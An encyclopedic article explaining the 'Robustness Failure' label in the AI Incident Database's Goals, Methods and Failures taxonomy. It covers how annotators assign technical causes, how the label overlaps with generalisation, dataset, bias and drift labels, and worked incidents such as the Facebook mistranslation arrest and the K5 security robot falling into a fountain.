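# The "Robustness Failure" label in the AI Incident Database's Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy

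## The AI Incident Database and its taxonomy of technical causes

"Robustness Failure" is a label in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of reported harms and near-harms involving AI systems. Annotators who have read about an incident, such as a crash or a wrongful arrest, can use the label to record their judgement about a technical cause. The label belongs to the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, which has three linked sets of labels for what a system was for, how its makers built it and why it failed. "Robustness Failure" is one of many technical causes in the third set, and annotators can assign several to the same incident.

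Robustness is a system's ability to keep working acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. For example, a camera system that counts pedestrians at a crossing might be trained on daylight footage but left running at night. The camera and software are unchanged, but people now appear as dark shapes and headlights wash out half the frame. Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use. The term comes from statistics, where the daylight and night pictures would be described as samples from different probability distributions. An error rate measured on daylight footage may therefore not hold at night.

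Distribution shift is a condition that a system faces, and the system may cope with it. Suppose a traffic light relies on a camera system to count pedestrians, and the system catches 98 in a hundred by day. If it catches 96 by night, it is fairly robust to darkness. If it catches only 60, and the light changes while people are still in the road, "robustness failure" would be a fair name for what happened. The AI Incident Database's first taxonomy used "robustness" in much this way. Annotators could mark a system that "operated unsafely because of features or changes in its environment", or in its inputs. A real example is Incident 36, an early entry, in which a woman in China was blamed for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a passing bus.

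### What the database collects

In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2021) explained that the collection was started because the field had no collective memory of its failures, so companies kept making the same mistakes with AI. Several people kept lists on Google Docs and GitHub, but finding incidents relevant to a particular product meant going through the lists link by link. With a searchable database, a product manager specifying a video recommender for children could find Incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate content, and write requirements to prevent a repeat. An engineer working on a self-driving car could find the incident involving a picture of a face on a bus and include pictures of people in the safety tests.

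The Partnership on AI, which technology companies fund and govern jointly with civil society groups, sponsored the early work on the AI Incident Database. The database launched publicly in November 2020, according to its *Blog*. It is now a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, an organisation chartered to advance it. The database's *About* page lists Sean McGregor as executive director, Daniel Atherton as lead incidents editor and Nikiforos Pittaras as editor of the GMF taxonomy.

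In the AI Incident Database, an incident is one event or a linked set of events, and a report is a single article or document about an incident. Incident 3, on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, already had 18 reports when McGregor described the database. McGregor wanted several reports for each incident partly because people disagree about what happened. In the Boeing case, they disagreed about how much technology and human factors were each to blame. Atherton and McGregor (2026) keep the same distinction in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, where a later lawsuit or regulator's finding about an event joins the existing incident as another report rather than starting a new one.

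The database's guide defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. It does not consider a system implicated if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. An event counts as a near-harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, an event counts if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own odd movement and shuts down, because that safeguard is built into the system.

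The word "alleged" matters more here. McGregor's 2021 definition covered situations in which AI systems caused, or nearly caused, real-world harm. The current definition requires only an allegation, and Atherton and McGregor state that the database does not adjudicate every factual claim. They also warn researchers that an incident's title summarises what sources support and is not a finding of technical causation. An annotator naming a technical cause therefore works from a record whose editors have declined to determine one.

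Aviation safety reporting is a model for the AI Incident Database and also shows what is missing from AI incident reporting. Aviation authorities define an accident as a case involving substantial damage or loss of life, and an incident as a case that substantially raises the risk of an accident. A cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it is an accident if it burns crew members first. Experts investigate using flight logs, and their finished report is stored with the record of the case in a shared database. McGregor partly credited this practice for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. McGregor took a second idea, numbered entries, from computer security. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system gives every publicly disclosed software weakness an identifier so that everyone can refer to the same flaw by the same name. It had assigned more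 than 141,000 identifiers by the end of 2020.

Numbering carried over to AI easily, but definitions were harder. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* page notes that computer scientists and philosophers still argue over what artificial intelligence is, so the editors rely on a growing set of rules. Investigation did not carry over. No crash investigator examines the AI system for the database, so the editors work from what newspapers, courts, regulators and companies choose to publish.

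The database held a little over 1,000 reports at launch and, according to the AI Incident Database's *Funding the AIID*, more than 5,000 by January 2026. In mid-November 2026 its home page showed an incident numbered 1828. That number is the best simple indication of the database's size, but it is not an exact count, because editors sometimes merge duplicate entries and retire a number.

The database grows quickly but unevenly. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 148 new incident numbers from May to July 2026 and cautioned against reading trends into them. Many concerned Kosovo, where Atherton had noticed manipulated media around an election and then searched back through the local press. The number of Kosovo incidents therefore reflects one editor's interest at least as much as it reflects events there. Any tally of technical causes is uneven in the same way, because annotators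 can label only the incidents that somebody has entered.

### Three sets of labels

McGregor designed the database to hold several taxonomies at once. They share the facts about each report, such as its title, date and authors. Classifications are a matter of judgement, so each taxonomy keeps its own, and the people who manage it need not agree with anyone else. The first taxonomy, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), appeared in July 2021. A later CSET taxonomy classifies incidents by the harm they did, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) presents the GMF taxonomy alongside it as the one concerned with causes of failure. A "Robustness Failure" label therefore records the judgement of GMF annotators rather than a position of the database as a whole.

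Pittaras and McGregor introduced the GMF taxonomy in a November 2022 preprint, *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*. They presented a revised paper under the same title at the SafeAI workshop in Washington in February 2023. "Open source" in the title refers to publicly available evidence, not software licences. The taxonomy was designed for such evidence because AI developers, unlike airlines, had no general duty to report their incidents with an analysis.

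The first of the three sets, AI System Goals, covers what the deployed system was meant to do, with labels such as "Face Recognition". The second, AI Methods and Technologies, covers how its makers built it, with labels such as "Transformer", the neural network design behind most language models. The third, AI Failure Causes, which appears on the database's own pages as "AI Technical Failure", covers technical reasons for the harm. One of its labels is "Concept Drift", a change over time in the relationship that a model has learned. For example, a spam filter may start to miss spam after spammers change their habits.

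The sets are ordered by how much an outsider can find out about each. Pittaras and McGregor hold that the goal is nearly always known and the method can often be known, but that the exact cause is rarely known outside the company, so identifying it needs expert analysis.

A recent entry in the AI Incident Database, Incident 1825, shows how reports can reveal less about a system's method than its goal, and less still about the cause of its failure. On 9 November 2026, the first day of a passenger trial in Toyooka, Japan, an autonomous bus detected a large oncoming vehicle, swerved left to avoid it and hit a stone wall. Nobody was hurt. An annotator could label the goal "Autonomous Driving". The bus must have had some means of detecting objects, since it detected the vehicle, but the city's notice, one of the reports filed under the incident, doesn't specify whether it used cameras, radar or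 laser scanning. The notice lists the cause as unknown and under investigation.

An expert could still suggest possible causes. The street may have been narrower than any in the training data, which would suggest a robustness failure. Or the software may have detected the wall correctly but miscalculated the clearance, or used a faulty map. An expert couldn't tell from the notice which of these happened, and plenty of news coverage contains even less detail.

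The labels assigned so far show that annotators hardly ever had to guess what a system was for, but were less sure of its methods. The taxonomy's page, AI Incident Database's *GMF*, lists only three goals as probable, each for a single incident. By contrast, annotators were almost certain that in 47 incidents the system included a convolutional neural network, a common design for analysing images, and they thought this probable in 39 more.

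### How a label is built

Every GMF label has a name of about one to three words and a description of up to about 30 words for annotators. Pittaras and McGregor deliberately kept the labels general so that each would fit many incidents. For example, they preferred "Clustering" (grouping similar data points) to "K-Means Clustering" (one method of doing so). Broad labels also suit limited evidence, because a reader of news reports can sometimes tell that a system grouped its users, but almost never which algorithm it used.

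The labels form a flat list, with none nested under another. The workshop paper describes this as provisional, with a hierarchy expected to emerge once annotators had covered more incidents. Until then, the list itself does not show whether "Robustness Failure" includes "Concept Drift", overlaps with it or excludes it. Two careful annotators could give different labels to the same case of a camera that cannot see at night without breaking a rule.

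Pittaras and McGregor also left the list of goals, methods and causes open, so an annotator who finds no suitable label can create one, and the vocabulary can develop with opinion in the AI safety research community. This is sensible in a field that changes as fast as AI, since a list closed in 2022 would by now have no suitable labels for many of the agent incidents of 2026. But unless annotators go back over earlier incidents, the absence of "Robustness Failure" from an old entry may mean only that the label did not exist when the incident was annotated.

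Each label also has one of two confidence levels. The taxonomy's page defines a "known" technical failure as one that "almost certainly contributes" to the failure in the incident, and a "potential" one as one that "probably contributes" to it. The workshop paper describes these levels as near-certain and above-average certainty. Neither version gives a numerical threshold, and there is no level for a cause that is merely possible. On a strict reading, an annotator who thinks a robustness problem is conceivable but unlikely should leave the label off.

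Pittaras and McGregor's first results show why they needed a verb as cautious as "contributes". Expert annotators gave each of the first 41 incidents, about an eighth of the database at the time, an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes. The number of labels rises from goals to methods to causes, as the evidence gets thinner. This is partly because a failure can have several causes. For instance, a system may have learned a bias from its data and also be too opaque for anyone to diagnose or correct it. But Pittaras and McGregor also attribute the multiple labels to the shortage of technical information in the reports, and an annotator who cannot tell which of three causes was at work may well list all three. Slightly more than half of all the labels in that first batch were marked "potential".

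A "known" label shows how sure the annotator is after weighing the reports, similar incidents and general technical knowledge. Annotators can use it even if the developer has confirmed nothing and nobody has examined the system. The most common technical-failure label on the taxonomy's page is "Generalization Failure", roughly a failure to carry over what a model learned in training to new cases. Annotators marked it "known" in 68 incidents and "potential" in only 24. Those figures are surprising given the premise that outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an AI incident. They make more sense if "known" means that an expert found the inference compelling. Such a conclusion is often reasonable, though still an inference, because a system that works in testing and fails in real use has almost by definition failed to generalise. Annotators can attach a supporting passage from a report, called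 a snippet, and a comment explaining their reasons so that others can check the label.

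## How an annotator assigns a technical cause

Annotators name the technical cause of an incident last, after working out what the system was for and roughly how its makers built it. Pittaras and McGregor divide the work into six steps and give a letter to each thing an annotator knows or infers. The letter *I* stands for the incident, which in practice means the text of its reports.

1. Label the system's goal, *G*, from the reports. A story about a mistranslation will nearly always mention translation.
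2. Search the database for past incidents with the same goal. These are *H*, the historical incidents, and they come with the labels that earlier annotators gave them.
3. Gather expert knowledge, *T*, about how such systems work and how they tend to fail.
4. Infer the methods, *M*, from the incident, its goal, the methods recorded for the incidents in *H*, and *T*.
5. Search again, this time for past incidents that share those methods, and update *H* with the results.
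6. Infer the failure causes, *F*, from the incident, its goal and its methods, together with the causes recorded for the incidents in *H* and the expert knowledge in *T*.

The notation comes from probability theory, but annotators don't calculate anything. Pittaras and McGregor call the past incidents "informative priors". A prior is what someone expects before looking at the evidence in a particular case. An annotator who finds that most labelled crashes of driverless cars involved camera-based object detection can reasonably expect the same of the next crash. The paper gives no rule for weighing that expectation against contrary evidence in a report, so annotators must use their judgement.

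Past incidents matter most when the reports give few details. For the Toyooka bus, almost everything in *M* and *F* would have to come from other driverless-vehicle incidents and from general engineering knowledge of such vehicles.

### What annotators record with a label

While reading, the annotator marks passages that mention technical terms, the system's use, its specifications or the harm, and can add comments or links to outside sources. The annotator then picks or creates a label and attaches at least one passage as a snippet. Next, the annotator assigns a confidence level, "known" or "potential", and writes a rationale for both the label and the level. Pittaras and McGregor consider the rationale especially important for labels that took a lot of experience or research, because those tend to be the least certain.

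The confidence level reflects more than the reports, so a cause may be marked "known" even when its snippet falls well short of establishing it. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since the rationale should contain the rest of the argument. But the field definitions on the AI Incident Database's taxonomy page call for a rationale only "if needed", and without one an outsider will probably not be able to tell why the annotator was so sure.

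### How "good morning" led to two causes

Pittaras and McGregor illustrate the procedure with a mistranslation. In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo of himself on Facebook, leaning against a bulldozer in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. He captioned it "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him and questioned him for several hours. The AI Incident Database lists the case as Incident 72, with 26 reports.

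The goal was clearly "Translation", and a search for that goal brought up two other incidents. In Incident 59, Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy". According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Turkish has a single pronoun, "o", for he, she and it, so the software had to choose a gender when translating into English. In Incident 216, the Chinese messaging app WeChat translated a neutral Chinese term for a black foreigner as a racial slur. Experts added what they knew about the design of translation systems and about two common problems, the shortage of text to learn from in some languages and the biases that machine-learning systems pick up.

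This material yielded two methods, "Neural Network" and "Distributional Learning". A news report directly supported the first, mentioning that Facebook had recently switched to neural networks for translation. In work on language, "Distributional Learning" usually means that a system learns a word's meaning from the words that appear around it.

The two causes were "Limited Training Data" and "Distributional Bias". For the first, the most relevant passage explains that Arabic has many dialects and that translation software often gets them wrong. If the man wrote in a dialect that was scarce in Facebook's training data, the software had little to go on. This is a good inference, although the passage is about Arabic in general and not about Facebook's data. (The taxonomy's page now lists "Limited Dataset", which looks like the same label under a new name.)

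"Distributional Bias", roughly a slant in the data that the system reproduces, has weaker support. None of the four passages in the worked example mentions bias, so the label must rest largely on the two past incidents and on general knowledge. In both incidents the software produced a prejudice that is common in human writing. Facebook's error could be similar if its training text linked Arabic with violence more often than with greetings. But the software could also have confused an unfamiliar phrase with a similar one, in which case a shortage of data would be enough to explain the error. A reader of the 26 reports can't tell which explanation is right, because investigating would require access to the training data and the model.

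On the incident's public page, the annotator comments that the dialect was "presumably" not represented adequately in the training data. The word "presumably" is a better indication of the strength of the evidence than the label is. The comment is filed under the goal, "Translation", along with the passage about dialects, so someone looking for the reasoning behind a cause might miss it.

An annotator could have argued for "Robustness Failure" from the same evidence. A system trained mostly on standard Arabic faces a distribution shift when it is given a dialect, and this one performed badly. Pittaras and McGregor instead chose labels for what was wrong with the data. Under the database's first taxonomy, CSET annotators could have chosen "Robustness" for this incident but chose "Specification", meaning that the system's behaviour did not match what its designers or operators intended.

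The arrest also had a cause that no technical label covers. According to the newspaper Haaretz, the police made the mistake because they relied on automatic translation. Somebody who read Arabic could have prevented the arrest without any change to the software. Pittaras and McGregor acknowledge that their first labels reflect the perspective of machine-learning engineers, and planned to bring in people who study ethics, governance and human factors.

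### The first 41 incidents

Annotators in Pittaras and McGregor's pilot assigned an average of 3.78 failure causes per incident, which implies about 155 cause labels. Goal and method labels bring the total to about 304. The annotators marked 48.68% of all these labels "known" and 51.32% "potential".

The near-even split covers goals, methods and causes together, and it probably makes the causes look more certain than they were. The paper does not give a separate figure for causes. About 148 of the 304 labels were "known", and about 49 of the 304 were goals. If annotators marked every goal "known", then about 99 of the 255 method and cause labels were "known", or 39%.

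Some of the 155 causes are related. In Incident 72, for instance, a shortage of data may have produced a bias. Pittaras and McGregor also point to systems that combine several models or perform several tasks, where more than one part can fail. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* notes that an incident lasting months or years may involve successive versions of a system, each with its own methods and faults.

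Annotating an incident took 20 to 30 minutes when the annotator had to create new labels, and about 3 to 5 minutes when suitable labels already existed. The database could hardly expect volunteers to label hundreds of incidents at the slower pace. But at the pilot's average of 7.4 labels per incident, 3 to 5 minutes allows 25 to 40 seconds per label, including the time to read the reports. An annotator could not read 26 articles about a mistranslation in 5 minutes, let alone research how Facebook's software worked. Annotators working quickly are also more likely to choose labels already on the list.

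Neither the workshop paper nor *Lessons for Editors* reports how often GMF annotators agree. To measure this, two people would label the same incidents separately, and a researcher would compare their labels and correct for chance agreement. Two annotators who each gave "Robustness Failure" to a random half of incidents would agree about half the time. Pittaras and McGregor mention agreement only as a standard that later versions of the data might have to meet.

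Pittaras and McGregor attribute disagreement between annotators to AI systems and failures that are opaque and hard to diagnose. That must often be true, but annotators can also disagree for reasons that have little to do with the incident, such as when two labels overlap or when a vision engineer and a linguist notice different things. Pittaras and McGregor also planned to show new annotators the labels that others had already assigned. This could help someone spot a cause they had overlooked, but any agreement measured afterwards would partly reflect copying.

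CSET took more precautions with its later taxonomy of harms. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1Charts*, two annotators classify every incident independently, colleagues review the results, and a random selection goes through a final quality check. Independent classification can reveal disagreements even about basic facts. For example, one CSET annotator dated Incident 59 to 2016 and another dated it to 2017. Trained annotators can certainly disagree about an incident's cause too. *Lessons for Editors* reports that better definitions and examples reduced variation between CSET's annotators but didn't eliminate it. The GMF taxonomy's page describes no equivalent double annotation.

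### When old labels become evidence for new ones

In the six steps, annotators use earlier labels as evidence, so an early mistake can spread even if everyone reads the reports carefully. Suppose that ten incidents involve similar translation systems, and that the reports on each fit a biased dataset and a small dataset equally well. The first annotator picks bias, more or less by chance. The second finds that incident in the search results and picks bias too. If the others do the same, the tenth will find nine precedents for bias and none for a shortage of data. A researcher who counts the labels will see ten cases of bias, although the last nine labels added no new information.

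Real annotators would not follow earlier labels so strictly, and real reports usually favour one explanation at least slightly. Still, "Robustness Failure" labels are not independent diagnoses, and a statistical test that treats them as independent will overstate the certainty of its result. The problem could grow with the collection. Annotators working after the pilot could consult its 41 incidents, and by the time of *Lessons for Editors*, 188 incidents had GMF labels.

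The fifth step creates a second way for mistakes to spread. An annotator who wrongly guesses that a system used a particular kind of neural network will then search for other incidents involving that kind of network. The annotator will treat the causes recorded for those incidents as evidence about a system that may work quite differently.

Annotators still have good reason to use precedents, because similar products often fail in similar ways. Doctors also begin with the common explanations for a set of symptoms, but they know what is common partly from cases in which a scan or an autopsy settled the diagnosis. Most GMF precedents have had no such check. In their guide for the database's editors, Atherton and McGregor warn against treating a link between related incidents as proof that they have the same cause, and the same caution applies to precedents.

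Searching by goal is at least more sensible than searching by wording, which can return unrelated incidents. For example, the page for Incident 72 automatically lists incidents with similar text, including one about a security robot that fell into a fountain.

It is an open question how much past labels distort new ones, but it would not be hard to test. One group of annotators could label a set of incidents with access to past labels, and another group could label the same incidents without them. If the first group's causes were much more uniform, past labels would be strongly influencing the choice of cause. Where investigators have since explained an incident, comparing both groups' labels with the investigators' findings would show whether access to past labels also made the new ones more accurate.

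Pittaras and McGregor's safeguards work better against other problems than against this one. Snippets let a reader check that a report contains what the annotator relied on, and rationales let a reader spot weak reasoning, such as the "presumably" in the rationale for Incident 72. They also proposed opening the annotation tools to small groups first, having moderators check new users' work, and correcting the data over successive versions. *Lessons for Editors* adds that reviewers can raise a label from "potential" to "known", or lower it, as they reconsider the evidence.

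These measures should catch careless reading and plainly unsuitable labels, but they cannot supply facts missing from the reports, and a reviewer who consults the same precedents may repeat the original mistake. Correcting one label also leaves the labels that were based on it unchanged. An annotator can mention past incidents in the rationale, but the taxonomy has no separate field for them. If someone removed "Distributional Bias" from Incident 59, there would be no simple way to find every later incident whose annotator had relied on it.

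## What "Robustness Failure" means beside similar labels

Pittaras and McGregor wanted each GMF label to have a short description telling annotators exactly what it meant. Neither their paper nor the taxonomy's page gives one for "Robustness Failure". The phrase occurs once in the paper, as an example of the causes in CSET's taxonomy, which Pittaras and McGregor considered too broad for technical analysis.

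Any account of the label's meaning is an inference from its name, the usual engineering sense of robustness and the labels around it. The most natural reading is that a system worked acceptably under the conditions its makers had prepared for, then failed when its inputs or surroundings changed. To apply the label on that reading, an annotator would need evidence of both the change and the acceptable performance before it. News reports often describe unusual circumstances, because these make an incident newsworthy, but they seldom mention how well the system worked beforehand.

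### How often annotators use the label

In July 2026 the taxonomy's page listed these technical failures, with the number of incidents for each:

| Known | Incidents | Potential | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization Failure | 68 | Limited Dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe Exposure or Access | 47 | Distributional Bias | 25 |
| Lack of Transparency | 42 | Generalization Failure | 24 |
| Distributional Bias | 39 | Incomplete Data Attribute Capture | 20 |
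| Misinformation Generation Hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

"Robustness Failure" is in neither list. The page shows at most five labels per field, in descending order, so these are almost certainly the most common ones. If so, annotators had marked "Robustness Failure" as "known" in at most 36 incidents and as "potential" in at most 15, and possibly in far fewer. Readers can get the exact counts by filtering incidents by label in Discover, the AI Incident Database's search tool, or by downloading the complete database.

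Annotators have used "Generalization Failure" 92 times in all. If the number of incidents with GMF labels is still close to the 188 of 2024, that is about half of them. Readers learn little about a particular incident from a label that common. Annotators probably also choose it for some incidents they would otherwise label "Robustness Failure", because they can apply it whenever a system fails in real use, without evidence that anything had changed.

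### Generalisation and robustness

The two ideas are easier to separate with numbers. Suppose that a camera system misses 1 in 100 pedestrians in its own training footage, 2 in 100 in new daylight footage of the same crossing, and 40 in 100 at night. Its error rate has risen by 39 percentage points between training and night-time use. One of those points comes from moving to new examples of the same kind, which statisticians call the generalisation gap. The other 38 come from distribution shift. In general:

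(error in use − error in training) = (error on new data of the same kind − error in training) + (error in use − error on new data of the same kind)

In the strictest sense, a large first bracket on the right is a generalisation failure and a large second bracket is a robustness failure. An engineer with the system and the footage could measure both. Someone reading the news has at best a rough idea of the error in use, and often knows of only one mistake, so they can't tell how much of the total belongs to each bracket.

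Many engineers also use "generalisation" more loosely, for the whole left-hand side. In that usage, a robustness failure is one kind of generalisation failure, so every incident with the narrower label could also have the broader one. Without a published description, an outsider can't tell which usage GMF annotators follow.

"Underfitting" is easier to distinguish because an underfitted model is too simple to learn the pattern even in its training data. If the camera system were underfitted, it would also miss many people in daylight. Evidence that a system had never worked well would favour "Underfitting" over "Robustness Failure".

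### Data, drift and hostile input

"Limited Dataset" presumably means that a system had too few examples to learn from, or too narrow a range of them. Good evidence would be a developer's account of the training data, or repeated errors on a type of input known to be scarce. A limited dataset often causes a robustness failure. If the camera system had no night footage in its training data, an annotator could reasonably use both labels. But either label can apply without the other. A system trained on millions of varied pictures may still fail when mud covers the lens, which is a robustness failure without a limited dataset. The reverse may happen when a system trained on few pictures of wheelchair users misses them in clear weather.

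"Distributional Bias" needs a different sort of evidence, because a slant shows up only across many cases. If a recruitment program learns from an employer's past decisions, it may keep rejecting women for the same jobs at the same company. The conditions of use haven't changed, so robustness is not the problem. The labels overlap when a group that was rare in the training data becomes common in use. For example, a city where most people have darker skin might adopt a face recognition system trained mainly on pale faces. Its errors would result from both a slanted dataset and a distribution shift.

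With "Concept Drift", the correct answer changes, though the input may stay the same. Filming a person at night is different because it changes the picture, but the correct answer is still "person". The best evidence of concept drift would be a gradual decline in accuracy that stops when the developer retrains the system on recent data. Concept drift is also a change after training, so an annotator who understands robustness broadly could use either label.

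It can be hard to establish even that the input changed in a way that mattered. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 208*, complaints about Tesla cars braking for no reason rose quickly in late 2021, around the time the company stopped fitting radar to its Model 3 and Model Y. More than 750 owners eventually complained to US regulators. If Tesla's software had learned to rely on radar and cameras together, losing the radar would be a serious distribution shift. But if Tesla had retrained the software to use cameras alone, the cars were getting the input it was built for, and the new version may just have been worse. One of the reports also mentions a software update at about the same time, so an ordinary bug is possible. Comparing cars with and without radar on the same software would help, but an annotator can't do that.

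Neither the workshop paper nor the taxonomy's page mentions an "Adversarial Data" label for hostile input, so the GMF taxonomy may not include one. In this fairly common kind of failure, someone deliberately constructs an input that makes a system misbehave. The evidence for it is a sign of intent, such as a doctored image or a coordinated campaign. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6*, Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within 24 hours, after users had taught it to post racist messages.

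An attack is a change in a system's inputs, so it could count as a robustness failure. Keeping attacks separate is useful in practice because people attacking a chatbot can look for a way around each new defence, while conditions at night stay the same when engineers add night footage to the training data. A product team reading old incidents would want to know which problem it was facing.

### Why several labels can fit one failure

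These labels overlap partly because they describe different stages of the same failure. For example, a developer collects too little data, the model learns a rule that holds only for that data, and the system makes a mistake when conditions change. "Limited Dataset" describes the start of that sequence, and "Robustness Failure" describes a point near the end. Both labels can be correct, and a flat list gives annotators no reason to choose one over the other.

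The jaywalking case is a good example. The software correctly recognised a businesswoman's face, but the face was on an advertisement. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 36*, a GMF annotator comments that the system had not detected the context of "not a living human". The annotator filed this comment under the goal, "Face Recognition", and the page shows no technical-failure label. An annotator could defend at least three:

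- "Limited Dataset", if the training pictures contained no advertisements.
- "Incomplete Data Attribute Capture", if that label means that the data lacked a relevant property, here any sign of whether a face belonged to a live person.
- "Robustness Failure", if faces on passing buses count as a change from the conditions the makers had prepared for.

The number of "Robustness Failure" labels thus depends on annotators' habits as well as what went wrong. An annotator who looks for the earliest cause will use the label less often than one who starts from the event. Adding the counts for related labels would not solve this, because one incident may have several of those labels and be counted more than once.

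A simple hierarchy would not work either. It could place "Robustness Failure" under "Generalization Failure" as a narrower kind, but it could not include a small dataset in the same way, because that is a possible cause of a robustness failure, not a kind of one. Separate fields for the data, the model and the operating conditions would probably work better, since an annotator could fill in one and leave another unknown.

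### Three other definitions of robustness

CSET's first taxonomy, CSETv0, has only three categories of failure, and their definitions are public. They are specification (unintended behaviour), robustness, and assurance (people could not adequately monitor or control the system while it was running). The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* lists 45 incidents under specification, 35 under robustness, 16 under assurance and 22 as unknown or unclear. These counts add up to 118, but about 100 incidents have CSETv0 labels, so annotators must have chosen more than one category for some of them.

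CSETv0 uses "robustness" more broadly than engineers do, because its definition covers "features or changes" in the environment. A lamp post is a feature, so if a delivery robot drives into one, CSET's annotators can call that a robustness failure even though nothing in the environment changed. The definition also covers any input, hostile or not, so the annotators included robustness among Tay's failures, along with specification and assurance.

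In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues used narrower categories. They examined 283 cases from the AIAAIC repository, a different collection of AI controversies, and sorted the ways deployed systems fail to work. Three of their categories cover failures that appear only after release. "Robustness Issues" are failures to cope with changing external conditions, such as new lighting or a misspelt search query. "Failure under Adversarial Attacks" requires an opponent trying to make the system fail, for example with a 3D-printed mask. "Unanticipated Interactions" are uses the designers had not planned for, by people who are not trying to harm the system. In Las Vegas, for instance, almost half of the police department's facial recognition searches in one year used unsuitable pictures.

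Under this scheme, Tay would most naturally count as an adversarial attack. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 241*, a chess-playing robot in Moscow broke the finger of a seven-year-old opponent who reached onto the board before the robot had finished its move. That incident would probably count as an unanticipated interaction.

Raji and colleagues' own examples show that the boundaries are still hard to apply. One of their robustness issues is a Google search about what to do during a seizure, which returned advice on what not to do. The question was ordinary, and the software apparently just handled negation badly. They file a hospital sepsis-prediction model under poor implementation because its makers may have tested it too little, but Raji and colleagues also report that it was poorly calibrated to other hospitals, which is a clear example of distribution shift.

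The broadest of the three definitions comes from a taxonomy of AI risks developed at MIT. Its subdomain 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness", covers systems that "fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions". The name combines two different problems. A camera system that misses 40 in 100 pedestrians at both noon and midnight lacks capability, while one that misses 2 at noon and 40 at midnight lacks robustness, which better street lighting might be enough to fix.

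Subdomain 7.3, which combines both problems, is the largest of MIT's subdomains in the database. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* lists 253 incidents under it, about a quarter of the 988 that a program has classified. MIT has other subdomains for security attacks and for unequal performance across groups, so some incidents that might raise questions of robustness are listed elsewhere. Tay is under "Exposure to toxic content", which describes what its users saw rather than why the chatbot produced it.

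Counts of "robustness" incidents under these schemes therefore cannot be compared with each other, and none can replace the missing GMF figure.

### The robot in the fountain

On 17 July 2017, a Knightscope K5 security robot fell down some steps into a fountain at Washington Harbour, an office and retail complex in Washington, DC. According to the AI Incident Database's *Report 1232*, the K5 is 1.5 metres tall, weighs 136 kilograms and travels at up to 5 kilometres an hour. The database lists the fall as Incident 68, with 29 reports, many of them jokes about office work driving the robot to despair.

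*インシデント 68*, the Japanese version of the AI Incident Database's page on the incident, shows all three of CSETv0's categories for the fall, and MIT's 7.3. It also shows two GMF labels, "Autonomous Drones" as a known goal and "Image Segmentation" (dividing a picture into regions such as floor and wall) as a potential method. The snippet for both is the same sentence from the technology site Engadget, which reports that a robot had "face-planted" into an indoor fountain. That sentence doesn't describe how the robot processed images, so the method must have been inferred from general knowledge of such robots.

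No GMF technical-failure label appears on the page, but annotators may still have assigned one. The page for the Tesla braking incident lists GMF among the taxonomies applied to it but shows no GMF labels, not even a goal. The following analysis is therefore about which labels the evidence could support, not which ones annotators chose.

The Independent reported that data from the robot's "black box" pointed to an accident, but the incident's page doesn't specify what kind. According to The Register's headline, the robot failed to spot stairs or water. If so, "Generalization Failure" is a reasonable label, provided the robot could usually detect steps elsewhere. "Robustness Failure" would require something more, such as reflections from the water that confused its sensors, or a type of step it hadn't encountered before. USA Today reported that the robot had been there for just a few days,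 which gives this label some support because the surroundings were new to the robot. However, Knightscope may have mapped them carefully before it started work.

The robot could instead have detected the steps and failed to stop. If its wheels slid on a loose or wet surface, "Robustness Failure" might still fit, but the problem would be its movement, so "Image Segmentation" would be irrelevant. If its map left out the steps, the data would be at fault, and "Incomplete Data Attribute Capture" might be closer. Nothing in the reports suggests a biased dataset, a change in what counts as a step, or an attacker. On this evidence, an annotator could defend marking "Robustness Failure" and "Generalization Failure" as "potential", but would need the details of the recovered data to mark either as "known".

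A year earlier, another K5 had knocked down a 16-month-old boy at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California, leaving him with a swollen foot. MIT's category for this is again 7.3, but CSET's annotators chose robustness alone, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 51* shows. The reason is hard to see from the definitions. Knightscope presumably intended neither this collision nor the other robot's fall into a fountain, so specification would fit both cases equally well. Nobody stopped the robot in time in either case, which is at least an argument for assurance.

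Some of the difference probably comes from the annotators. Both robots were K5s, but the annotators rated the autonomy of the one in Palo Alto as "High" and the one in Washington as "Medium". They listed laser ranging, sonar, video and several other inputs for Palo Alto, but only "Photographs" for Washington.

Labelling the Palo Alto incident only as a robustness failure is also odd because shopping centres normally have small children in them, and a local newspaper had written about the robot's arrival there in May, about two months before the collision. If "Robustness Failure" requires a change in conditions, the label fits the newly arrived robot in Washington better.

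## How the labels are used and what they can show

GMF labels are most useful for finding past incidents. In the Discover search tool, someone designing a driver-assistance system can select "Autonomous Driving" as the goal and get a list of incidents (37 as of July 2026). Also selecting a technical failure shortens the list. The AI Incident Database compares these filters to the ones on a shopping site.

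A wrong label does little harm in a search like this. An engineer who filters by "Robustness Failure" and finds an incident caused by a faulty map spends a few minutes reading about it, and may find it useful anyway. Missing labels matter more, because the filter hides every incident that nobody has annotated.

In 2024 a feature called Risk Checklists also used the labels, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. To illustrate a system's risks, users could look up past incidents by its goals, methods and possible failures. By September 2026 the feature was no longer in the site's main menu, so it may have been retired.

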